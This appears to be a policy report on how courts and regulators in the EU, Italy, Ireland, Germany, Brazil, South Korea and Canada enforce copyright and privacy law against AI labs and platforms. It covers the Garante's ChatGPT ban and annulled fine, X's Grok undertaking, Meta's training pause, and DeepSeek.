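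In a January 2026 opinion, the court's adviser, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, rejected the idea that a publisher infringes simply because users can get around its block. He also concluded that a publication can count as a communication to the public in a country even if it is not aimed there. Rosati noted that the second point would help copyright owners, since they would no longer need to prove targeting.

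On 9 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), agreed with him about the VPN. If a publisher uses a "state of the art" block, the work does not legally count as published in the blocked country, even if some users get around the block. Otherwise, one country's copyright could restrict readers in countries where the work is not protected. The judges did not rule separately on targeting, but they came close to Rantos's view. A publisher who knows, or should know, that a work is still protected somewhere must take effective measures to keep users there out, and infringes by failing to do so. If the block is too weak, the publisher is responsible, not the VPN provider. The Dutch courts still have to check whether this block meets the standard.

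The court held that the declaration button was not an effective measure because it depends on the user's honesty. By that reasoning, a lab does not keep its product out of a country merely by forbidding use there in its terms of service. The court also declined to require logins or subscriptions, because they would have deprived other readers of free and open access. That reason is weaker for a chatbot that already requires an account and a payment card, so a court could expect a lab to check those as well as the user's IP address.

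The judgment concerns free publication of a text and does not settle whether a lab infringes by keeping a copy in a model's weights.

### Enforcement where the lab has something to lose

A judgment from one EU country takes effect in the others without a new trial, so a claimant who wins in Munich can pursue the defendant's assets in Dublin. In the United States, enforcement depends mostly on state law. Many states recognise foreign judgments for sums of money, but the model statutes they have adopted exclude fines and other penalties, so a regulator cannot use them to collect a GDPR fine in California. American judges also have more freedom to refuse foreign injunctions, particularly those that restrict speech.

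Equustek, a small Canadian technology firm, won an order requiring Google to remove the websites of one of Equustek's rivals from its search results worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. Google then went to a federal court in California, which held that American law protected search engines from such liability and barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States. In 2018 the Canadian court that had issued the order refused to change it, because American law did not require Google to show the websites. The order remained in force in Canada, where Google had an office and revenue to protect.

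Even large fines may achieve little against a company with no local presence. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web. By 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities had fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it complained that the earlier ones had not changed the company's behaviour.

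Frontier labs are more exposed to foreign enforcement than Clearview because they sell subscriptions to the public, have business customers, and employ people in the countries that regulate them. A court can seize payments that local customers owe, and daily penalties for disobedience soon cost more than compliance. Regulators can also act through intermediaries such as app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to Apple and Google as unlawful content because DeepSeek sent German users' data to China. Apple and Google then had to decide whether to keep offering it. An app store can remove an app in one country and leave it available elsewhere, so this kind of pressure tends to have only regional effects.

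Brazil used most of these methods against the social network X in 2024. X had refused to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its representative. The Supreme Court then had X blocked nationwide, set daily fines for people who used a VPN to reach it, and took money from the accounts of X and of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X appointed a new representative, paid its fines and blocked the accounts. Service resumed after less than six weeks.

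Governments can push back on a company's behalf. The US Treasury sanctioned the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes in July 2025, partly over his orders against American platforms, and lifted the sanctions that December. The United States has since tried a more conventional approach in Europe. In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department argued that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

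That argument is weak for a company with a Dublin subsidiary and millions of European users. An intervener also cannot decide the case. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court and that a single case would not affect its wider relations with Washington. But the intervention may make regulators hesitate before opening another investigation, and a lab that expects its government's help has more reason to fight a fine in court.

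Companies that choose to comply also face pressure. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign governments could break American law. A lab that extended a European content rule to American users would have to consider that risk, which raises the cost of a worldwide standard (L in the earlier algebra) but not of a regional version.

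### Does the scope of an order decide the lab's response?

In this algebra, a territorial order gives a company reason to geofence, since it faces no penalty outside the territory. A worldwide order leads it to adopt one standard only under certain conditions. In the invented example with stronger enforcement, two versions were worth 50 to the lab and one worldwide standard was worth 20. If a worldwide order adds an expected penalty R for the unrestricted version abroad, two versions are worth 50 − R, so the lab prefers one standard only if R exceeds 30.

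A very demanding worldwide order can also make the lab leave the market. If the loss from applying the rule everywhere is 90 instead of 50, one standard is worth 100 − 30 − 90 = −20 to the lab. The lab will keep two versions if R is below 50 and leave if R is above 50. A court without power over the lab's other markets cannot take more from the lab than its local business is worth, however large the penalty.

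The cases support the first half, but the order of events weakens the causal claim. Google had offered its country-based removal before the Court of Justice ruled, and the Anne Frank website had its block in place before the Fonds sued. Neither court made the defendant geofence, though both accepted in principle a division the defendant had already designed. Facebook's block in Austria is better evidence, since it followed a court order and applied only in that court's country. But Facebook could easily have deleted the comment everywhere, and it chose the narrower response.

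The Equustek order required Google to remove links worldwide, but only to one company's websites. Google did not adopt a general rule of removing links everywhere when a Canadian court objects, and it sued to limit the order's effect in America. A company can comply with worldwide orders about particular links or posts by making exceptions worldwide, without changing its general standard.

The Delhi court issued no injunction in ANI's case, but OpenAI had already excluded ANI's website from its web crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and from ChatGPT's search functions. Pages that OpenAI does not collect are missing from its next model in every country, so the exclusion had worldwide effect without a court order. The lawsuit may have caused it, but a publisher's objection could have led to the same block without a suit, and OpenAI loses very little by excluding one website. In this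 case, the reach of the change seems to depend more on whether the company changes its data or its answers than on the territory named in an order.

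## Italy's case against ChatGPT and the move to an Irish regulator

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the product within a month to bring it back. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million over the way it had launched ChatGPT. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, because by the time of the fine the responsible regulator was in Ireland.

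### The block and the return

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and emailed everyone it thought might be affected, including 440 people in Italy. It reported the breach to the regulator in Ireland, where it was about to open a subsidiary, and assumed that the Irish regulator would pass the news on. The Italian regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of the breach from the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine.

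On 30 March the Garante's president temporarily banned OpenAI, by emergency order, from processing the data of people in Italy. He objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal ground for training on it. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or risk a fine, La Voce di New York (2023) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder (2023).

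Blocking Italian users stopped OpenAI from collecting their new chats. The block did not affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both models remained available elsewhere.

The Garante did not press that point. After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers, it offered on 11 April to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, set out in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023). By the end of April OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and show it to users before they signed up. OpenAI also had to let people in Italy object to that training and have false statements about them corrected or, if correction was impossible, erased. It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified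 training on their chats. It had to rely on consent or on legitimate interests, and if it chose legitimate interests, it had to give users an easy way to refuse. Everyone connecting from Italy also had to state their age. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media, and until 30 September to start verifying users' ages.

OpenAI could meet all nine conditions without retraining a model. It chose legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing personal data and reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, as Blitz Quotidiano reported.

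### What OpenAI changed, and for whom

The table lists the main changes, the people they applied to and what else might explain them.

| Change | When | Who got it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice explaining training on personal data | April 2023 | Anyone who opened the website; returning Italian users saw a page linking to it | OpenAI had already revised its privacy policy in mid-March |
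| Control over training on one's own chats | By request from launch; online form in February 2023; new form and account setting in April 2023 | Form: Europe. Setting: worldwide | Earlier versions predate the ban; business customers wanted more control |
| Form to object to training on data about oneself, open to non-users | April 2023 | Europe | Few: non-users had no such route before |
| Stating one's age | April 2023 | Required for Italy; possibly wider for new accounts | Concern about children elsewhere |
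| Age verification by an outside company | Autumn 2023 | Italy only | None obvious |
| Irish company as provider and data controller | Founded March 2023; took over in February 2024 | EEA and Switzerland | OpenAI was setting it up before the ban |
| Separate European privacy policy | When the Irish company took over | EEA | Followed from the Irish company |

Age verification is the clearest case of a change the Garante caused. OpenAI hired Yoti, a British company, which estimates a user's age from a selfie or checks an identity document or credit card. Yoti passes only a session number and the result to OpenAI. The impact assessment that OpenAI gave the Garante covered only users in Italy. OpenAI maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required such a check and that it had agreed to one voluntarily. That position gave it no reason to introduce one elsewhere. In the earlier algebra,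 a check at sign-up is easy to confine to one country (a low D), while asking every user in the world for a selfie or a passport would probably have lost OpenAI many sign-ups (a high L).

The Garante required an objection form for people connecting "at least" from Italy, and OpenAI went further by offering it to people across Europe. At a hearing in 2024, the company confirmed that non-users had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened, so this change too was fairly clearly a result of the intervention. The GDPR gives people in France and Spain the same right to object, so an Italy-only form would have invited the same demand from another authority.

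OpenAI told the Garante that when it grants an erasure request, it keeps the data out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training of future models. Only Europeans could use the request form, but ChatGPT uses the same model weights everywhere, so granting a request from someone in Italy also slightly changes the model that people use in other countries.

The evidence of Italy's influence is weaker for users' control over their chats. Users could opt out of having their conversations used for training from the day ChatGPT launched, though at first they had to write to customer support. On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to turn off chat history, and chats held with history off were not used for training. The Garante's demand probably hastened this, but companies were also worried that staff would paste confidential material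 into ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced a business version the same day.

When ChatGPT returned, the Garante described the measures as applying to European users and non-users and "in some cases" to people outside Europe, according to VelvetMag (2023). The table supports this. OpenAI made the easiest changes worldwide, gave people across Europe the rights that EU law already grants them, and limited the most intrusive measure to the one country that demanded it.

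### The fine

For its information campaign, OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* in May 2023 and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, without first agreeing the content with the Garante, as the order required. The Garante objected strongly, and in June it also found OpenAI's revised plan inadequate. OpenAI later said that it had no marketing department at the time and attributed the dispute to a misunderstanding.

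On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR, mainly through its conduct before the ban. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" with an English-only interface and had not aimed it at Italy. It argued that the GDPR did not apply to the company until people in the EU found ChatGPT and began using it as a service, and that by then OpenAI had collected its web data and trained GPT-3 in the United States.

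The Garante rejected this defence. On 2 November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, and it announced the fine on 20 December in *ChatGPT, il Garante privacy chiude l'istruttoria* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March breach to the regulator, had no age checks, and had given users an unclear privacy policy that was available only in English and did not mention non-users. It also penalised OpenAI for the earlier failed campaign and ordered it to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

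The Garante's finding about training was narrower than headlines suggested. The regulator objected that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground before it began training. The first draft of OpenAI's impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and its assessment of legitimate interests was undated. A lab could avoid that breach by documenting its legal ground before training. The Garante had told OpenAI in 2023 that it could choose legitimate interests, so even if the fine had survived, it would not have shown other labs whether that ground covers training on the public web.

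OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and challenged it in a Rome court. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI obtained a guarantee for the full €15 million from a bank or insurer. OpenAI obtained the guarantee in May.

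### Why the Rome court annulled it

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a firm's lead authority is the data protection authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority makes decisions after consulting the other authorities concerned. A firm with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and each national authority can act for people on its own territory.

OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. This was 20 days after the Garante's formal accusation and more than eight months before its final decision.

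The Garante answered that OpenAI had completed the breaches before Ireland became involved, so Italy kept the power to punish them. It had sent Ireland only what it considered ongoing, probably the complaint about false statements, which appears in the accusation but not among the breaches for which it fined OpenAI.

In a judgment of 18 March 2026, published with its reasoning on 28 May, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed. Judge Damiana Colla relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. According to the Board, if a company sets up its first EU establishment while a case is pending, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority. Only a final decision settles which authority is competent. Since Ireland became lead authority before the Garante issued its final decision, the Garante should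 have handed over the whole file in February 2024.

The Garante pointed out that the Board had described the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches. Judge Colla drew the opposite conclusion from that word, reasoning that the Board would not have written "mainly" if it had meant only continuing breaches. She added that if competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the merits to decide who could bring the case, and two authorities could end up splitting one investigation. Other authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had already sent their files to Dublin.

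She did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections to the decision, including its claims that the GDPR did not yet apply in November 2022 and that legitimate interests gave it a legal basis for training. As a result, nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the reasoning unpersuasive, arguing in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that Judge Colla explained how Italy lost authority over the case but not how Ireland could gain it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland during the launch. They think there may now be no authority that can act on the breaches of 2022 and 2023. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it describes the file as simply passing to the Irish authority,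 which it presumes will take up the allegations.

The wording of the GDPR partly supports Christakis and Monga. It defines cross-border processing as processing in the context of a firm's establishments in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. But the gap they describe matters less for training than for a single failure to report a breach, because OpenAI still trains models on web data and offers them in Europe. The Irish authority can therefore examine whether that is lawful now, even if it cannot act on OpenAI's conduct in 2022.

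In March 2026 the Garante wanted to read the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. There has been no public report of an appeal since. In such cases Italian law allows only a challenge before the Court of Cassation, not an ordinary appeal. The challenge must normally be brought within six months of the judgment's filing, not counting August. By early December 2026 the deadline had passed or was about to.

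### Did enforcement fail?

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the Rome ruling, is subtitled "A lot of noise, one fine, zero survivors". Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states had looked into ChatGPT, but none had published a final decision about its launch. Soon after Italy's fine, an official from another country's authority had said that its decision was ready and would appear very soon, but it never did. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon. The court largely upheld the regulator's findings of breaches but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

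The same article also presents the opposite case. Within weeks of the ban, and before any fine, OpenAI published a notice, let people opt out of training and began to deal with age checks. The annulment did not undo any of this, because Judge Colla annulled only the November 2024 decision, and OpenAI had made its main changes in response to the March and April 2023 orders.

Both readings are partly right because the ban and the fine served different purposes. The ban immediately cut OpenAI off from the Italian market, and the regulator lifted it in exchange for specific changes. Apart from the failed information campaign, the fine punished conduct from before the ban. OpenAI had already corrected most of that conduct, so collecting the fine would have changed little about ChatGPT in Italy. The fine was valuable as a warning to other labs and a way to settle what the law requires, and enforcement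 did fail in those respects.

OpenAI probably moved so fast to protect its access to the whole EU, not just to Italy. If the €15 million fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, that revenue was below €1 million. Italy's objections would have applied equally in every other EU country, and in April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT. A smaller country outside a bloc might have got much less by making the same demands.

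The Cross-Border Data Forum's article goes too far in claiming that OpenAI would not have opened a European office or published a European privacy policy voluntarily. OpenAI was already forming the Irish company when the Garante acted, and large American technology firms commonly base themselves in Dublin. The ban may have persuaded OpenAI to finish setting up the company sooner.

### What an establishment does to a lab's exposure

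A lab with European users but no European establishment can face the authorities of all 30 EEA countries at once. If each authority independently has a 3% chance of fining the lab in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. With an establishment, the lab faces one lead authority, which would need a 60% chance of fining it for the risk to be as high.

The lead authority's decision covers users across Europe, though, so one fine can be much larger. Other authorities can also object to a draft decision. Several objected in the Irish case against WhatsApp, and the European Data Protection Board then made Ireland raise the fine, which came to €225 million in 2021 (PPC Land, 2026).

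Critics say Ireland is a lenient regulator. The campaign group noyb, which brings many privacy complaints, says Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. The low share reflects appeals more than leniency, since companies had challenged most of the fines in court. The Irish authority has also won changes without fines, including a pause in Meta's training on European posts and a court undertaking from X.

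On the Rome court's reasoning, a lab can also wait until an authority opens a case, then set up in another country and have the case moved there, as long as it does so before the final decision. Founding a company there is not enough, because Judge Colla counted from the date the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, almost eleven months after it was founded. ADVANT Nctm therefore describes the choice of country and the speed of recognition as strategic tools for managing risk.

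A lab established in Ireland can still face legal action in other EU countries. Users can sue at home, and the one-stop-shop does not bind copyright owners. In an emergency, an authority outside the lead country can also act alone on its own territory for up to three months. The Garante's block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, so it could still impose a similar block on a lab with a Dublin office, but it would have to leave the long investigation and any fine to Ireland.

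### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek responded to the Garante in almost the opposite way. In January 2025 the authority asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, although Italians were using its chatbot. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing their data, and the ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Christakis and Monga count about a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, with no lead authority because it has no establishment in the EU.

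DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It admitted that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and, in mid-February 2025, stopped new downloads of its app in the country while the commission investigated. People who already had the app could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and that it had sent the text of users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean, and let users refuse both the transfers and the use of their prompts for training. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

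Korea demanded several of the same things that Italy had obtained from OpenAI two years earlier, and DeepSeek could have offered them to Italians as well. The demands therefore do not explain why it made concessions in Korea but not in Italy. One possible reason is that conceding in Korea settles matters with one regulator, while accepting in Italy that the GDPR applies would weaken DeepSeek's position before every other European authority. DeepSeek might avoid this problem by opening an office in one EU country and dealing mainly with that country's authority, as OpenAI did. But it would then have assets in Europe that a court could seize, and it would have to justify sending Europeans' data to China.

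Italy's ban on DeepSeek also limits access to the company's models less than the 2023 ban limited access to OpenAI's. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an Italian company can run the model on its own servers without sending anything to China. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so when it left Italy, people there lost ordinary access to them.

### Canada and the question of consent

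Canadian regulators had been investigating ChatGPT since spring 2023. In May 2026 they found that it had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reports. Their case was not transferred to another regulator, as Italy's was to Ireland's, so they reached a conclusion on the substance while European regulators were still settling who could decide.

That conclusion also shows the limits of the changes OpenAI made for Italy. The Garante let OpenAI rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, as long as people could opt out. Canadian privacy law generally requires consent unless a specific exception applies, and a user who never found the opt-out has not clearly consented. If OpenAI asked every user for permission before training on their chats, it would satisfy both systems, but it would probably lose most of them. It also could not ask everyone whose name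 appears on the public web.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner cannot impose fines. The commissioner can make recommendations, sign a compliance agreement with a company or take it to the Federal Court, so a finding changes a product mainly when the company agrees to the change. The commissioner has no power comparable to the Garante's, which could immediately cut OpenAI off from ChatGPT's Italian users.

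## European users' posts and chats: training and retention rules that differ by region

Companies that run social networks and chatbots usually store each post or chat with the user's account and know the account's country, so they can filter out Europeans' data before a training run. They cannot do the same with pages copied from the open web, which rarely show where the people they mention live. D, the cost of a regional version in the earlier algebra, is therefore very low for users' own data. X, Meta and OpenAI have all adopted one rule for European accounts and another for most others.

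### X's promise to the Irish High Court

X, formerly Twitter, supplies its users' public posts as training data for Grok, the family of models made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From 7 May 2024, this included posts by people in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Irish Data Protection Commission, X's lead authority, claimed in court that it had asked X to stop using the posts or delay the next version of Grok, and that X had refused.

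In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. It was the first time the regulator had used this power under Ireland's Data Protection Act, and the first time any lead authority in Europe had taken such a step. It wanted the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit X's use of personal data for developing or training any machine learning system, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*. X called the orders "draconian" and said they would stop it from running the platform in Europe. X had a point about their breadth, since social networks also use machine learning to rank posts and catch spam.

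The judge, Leonie Reynolds, agreed that the matter was urgent. X had introduced its protective measures months after it began using the posts, and had not extended them to all users at once. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September it permanently undertook to delete those data and not process them. Its lawyer told the court that X had already deleted them, and the judge struck out the case.

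The regulator got much less than it had asked for. The undertaking covered less than three months of data, and only from users in the EEA. X remained free to train on posts from users elsewhere, including the United States and Brazil. The reported terms did not prohibit training on Europeans' later posts. They also did not require xAI to retrain anything, although the judge understood that the posts had already gone into an early version of Grok. Deleting a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, which sounds broader than the terms were.

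The court case almost certainly caused the change, because X had refused the same request beforehand and then agreed to it only for the region whose regulator sued. X also gave up little, since it had already used the data.

The privacy group Noyb complained to authorities in nine EU countries, according to Heise's *Suspected GDPR violations*. In April 2025, shortly after xAI took over X, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X could lawfully train Grok on EEA users' public posts. X uses people's posts unless they opt out through a setting, which TechRadar's *Grok AI is under investigation in the EU over potential GDPR violations* describes.

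### What European regulators ask about a model

The undertaking left the legal questions behind the case unresolved. On the day the case ended, the Data Protection Commission (2024) referred those questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board replied on 17 December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion covers whether a model contains personal data, when a lab may rely on legitimate interests, and what happens to a model trained unlawfully.

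Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so nobody can use it to demand changes to anonymous weights. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models do not contain personal data. The Board decided that authorities must judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, and an insignificant likelihood that its answers to queries could reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Authorities must consider every method that the lab or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Researchers have extracted training text from GPT-4, Claude and several versions of Llama (Pesch 2025, *AI hot mess*), so large general-purpose models may struggle to pass this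 test.

On legitimate interests, the Board set out three steps:

1. The lab must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it, and the amount of personal data must be proportionate.
3. People's rights and interests must not outweigh the lab's. Authorities consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends on whether their data were public, what relationship they had with the company and which privacy settings they had.

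A lab that fails the third step can add safeguards to tip the balance, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count.

The consequences of unlawful training depend on who uses the model and on whether it still contains personal data. If the lab that trained the model also runs it, authorities decide case by case whether the breach makes running it unlawful too. If another company runs it, that company should have checked how the lab obtained the data, and more thoroughly if a court or authority had already found a breach. A European firm that downloads published weights may therefore have to investigate a training run on another continent. If the lab has made the model truly anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier breach does not make this unlawful.

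That last rule gives labs a strong reason to make it hard to extract data from their models. It also limits what regulators can do after training. A lab that trained a model unlawfully could still be fined, but it could keep the model in service if the model is anonymised.

### Meta's pause and return

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it wanted to train its Llama models on posts by adults in the EEA. In June it told users that training would begin on the 26th. Noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead, and it began training on 27 May, almost 50 weeks after the pause.

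The Cross-Border Data Forum says Meta resumed under conditions that "bore little resemblance" to its original proposal. Meta had improved the notices it sent by email and in its apps, made the objection form easier to use, removed some identifying details from the data before training, and added filters to the model's output. But in June 2024 Meta had already offered an objection form, though Pesch describes it as very well hidden, and had promised to use only public content and leave out minors' accounts. Meta still does not ask for consent, and it still uses the public posts of every adult who does not object. An objection stops only future use.

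Meta still compares well with its rivals on openness. Pesch, who is otherwise very critical, credits Meta with announcing the training in advance and giving users a say. Many X users learned from another user's viral post that Grok was training on their posts, and LinkedIn reportedly trained on its users' data before it updated its privacy policy.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission got these changes through what it calls supervision, which it describes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies voluntarily show the regulator their plans, and it tries to influence a product before the European launch. This can be faster than an inquiry. In Meta's case, the regulator consulted the other European authorities, made recommendations and asked for a report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. But the process produces no ruling that binds competitors, and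 users can't see what the company originally proposed unless somebody publishes it.

### The Cologne court refuses to stop the training

On 12 May 2025, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from resuming AI training, with a penalty of up to €250,000 per breach. A German court could hear the case because it was a collective suit, even though Ireland's data protection authority is Meta's lead regulator. The claim covered users' public posts but not their conversations with Meta's AI.

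The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs. The association suggested training on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on users' conversations with the AI, but the judges were not persuaded that any of these would work as well.

The judges struggled more with the balance of interests. Users could not reasonably have expected Meta to train on anything they posted before 26 June 2024, when it had first planned to begin. The judges allowed Meta to use the older posts anyway, because users had about six weeks to object or make them private. They acknowledged that this did not help people who appear in someone else's posts, and that schools, clubs and businesses could not object for their accounts. They considered the intrusion on those people fairly minor, partly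 because Meta had removed some identifying details.

The weakest part of the judgment concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing. People can waive that protection for themselves by publishing such facts, but not for anyone else. The court accepted that Meta's dataset would include sensitive facts about third parties. It reasoned that the prohibition would apply only once the person concerned asked for removal, a rule borrowed from an EU judgment about search engines. But a lab cannot easily remove a fact from trained weights the way a search engine can remove a link. The judges knew this, since Meta had told them that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade. They also said that a court hearing the full case might have to refer the question to the Court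 of Justice.

The association also argued that Meta broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data, by putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set. The court held that this restriction covers linking data about the same person across services, which Meta was not doing.

Pesch, a law professor, spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. She criticises the judges for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager in California and for giving weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator issued the night before, which cited no GDPR provisions. The court said it saw no reason to depart, just for consumers in Germany, from safeguards that European authorities had spent months developing. That is a reasonable concern in an urgent case, but it meant the judges deferred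 to a regulator that had made no formal decision.

Germany nearly had its own rule. Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened an urgent procedure against Meta and planned to ban training on data about people in Germany for at least three months. He dropped the plan after the judgment so that Europe would have a consistent position.

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training on 27 June 2025, a month after it had begun. On 12 August the judges dismissed the application as not urgent enough. Claimants probably have to seek an emergency order before training starts, when there is least evidence about what the model will retain. The Cologne judgment is final, but Heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties may still bring ordinary proceedings, where judges would have time to hear experts and refer questions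 to the EU Court of Justice.

In October 2026, Norwegian media companies sued Meta over new terms for business accounts on Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *Norwegische Medien verklagen Meta wegen geplanter Nutzung journalistischer Inhalte für KI* (2026). The companies say the terms let Meta use their articles, photos and videos for AI without permission.

### What Meta offered in other countries

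Meta planned much the same training in several countries, so its choices can be compared directly.

| Where | When Meta trained on public posts | What users were offered | Who applied pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | From May 2025, after a pause of almost 50 weeks | Notices by email and in the apps, and an improved objection form | The Irish regulator, after consulting other authorities |
| United Kingdom | From autumn 2024, after a pause of about three months | Notices in the apps and a simpler objection form | The Information Commissioner's Office |
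| Brazil | Halted in July 2024, allowed again from the end of August | Notices by email and in the apps, and a simpler form that non-users could also use | The data protection authority, which banned the training and threatened daily fines |
| United States | Since at least 2023, without a pause | No general right to object, though users could make their posts private | No federal regulator with a comparable law |

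The differences follow the law in each place. The GDPR, its British version and Brazil's data protection law all give people some right to object, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. Meta had built an objection form for Europe and could have offered it to Americans with little technical work. But Meta would have lost the posts of everyone who used the form, and no regulator could make it offer the form to Americans.

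*AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) compares the British and European cases and blames the delay on how the EU applies the GDPR. The UK and the EU have nearly the same law, but Arnal counts 46 authorities in the EEA whose interpretations could differ, including 16 in the German states, while the UK has one regulator. She says the UK regulator quickly determined that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, but the regulator stressed that it had not approved the training and that Meta remained responsible for complying.

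The dates only partly support her explanation. Ireland put its questions to the Board nearly 12 weeks into the pause, and the Board took about 15 weeks to answer. Meta's revised plan, the regulator's review and notifying users took the remaining 23 weeks. A single European regulator could have avoided the 15-week wait, but it would still have had to review the plan.

### An order to keep chats instead of deleting them

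Data protection authorities usually want companies to delete data, but an American judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep it. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted, as possible evidence of infringement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but from May 2025 it had to keep them indefinitely.

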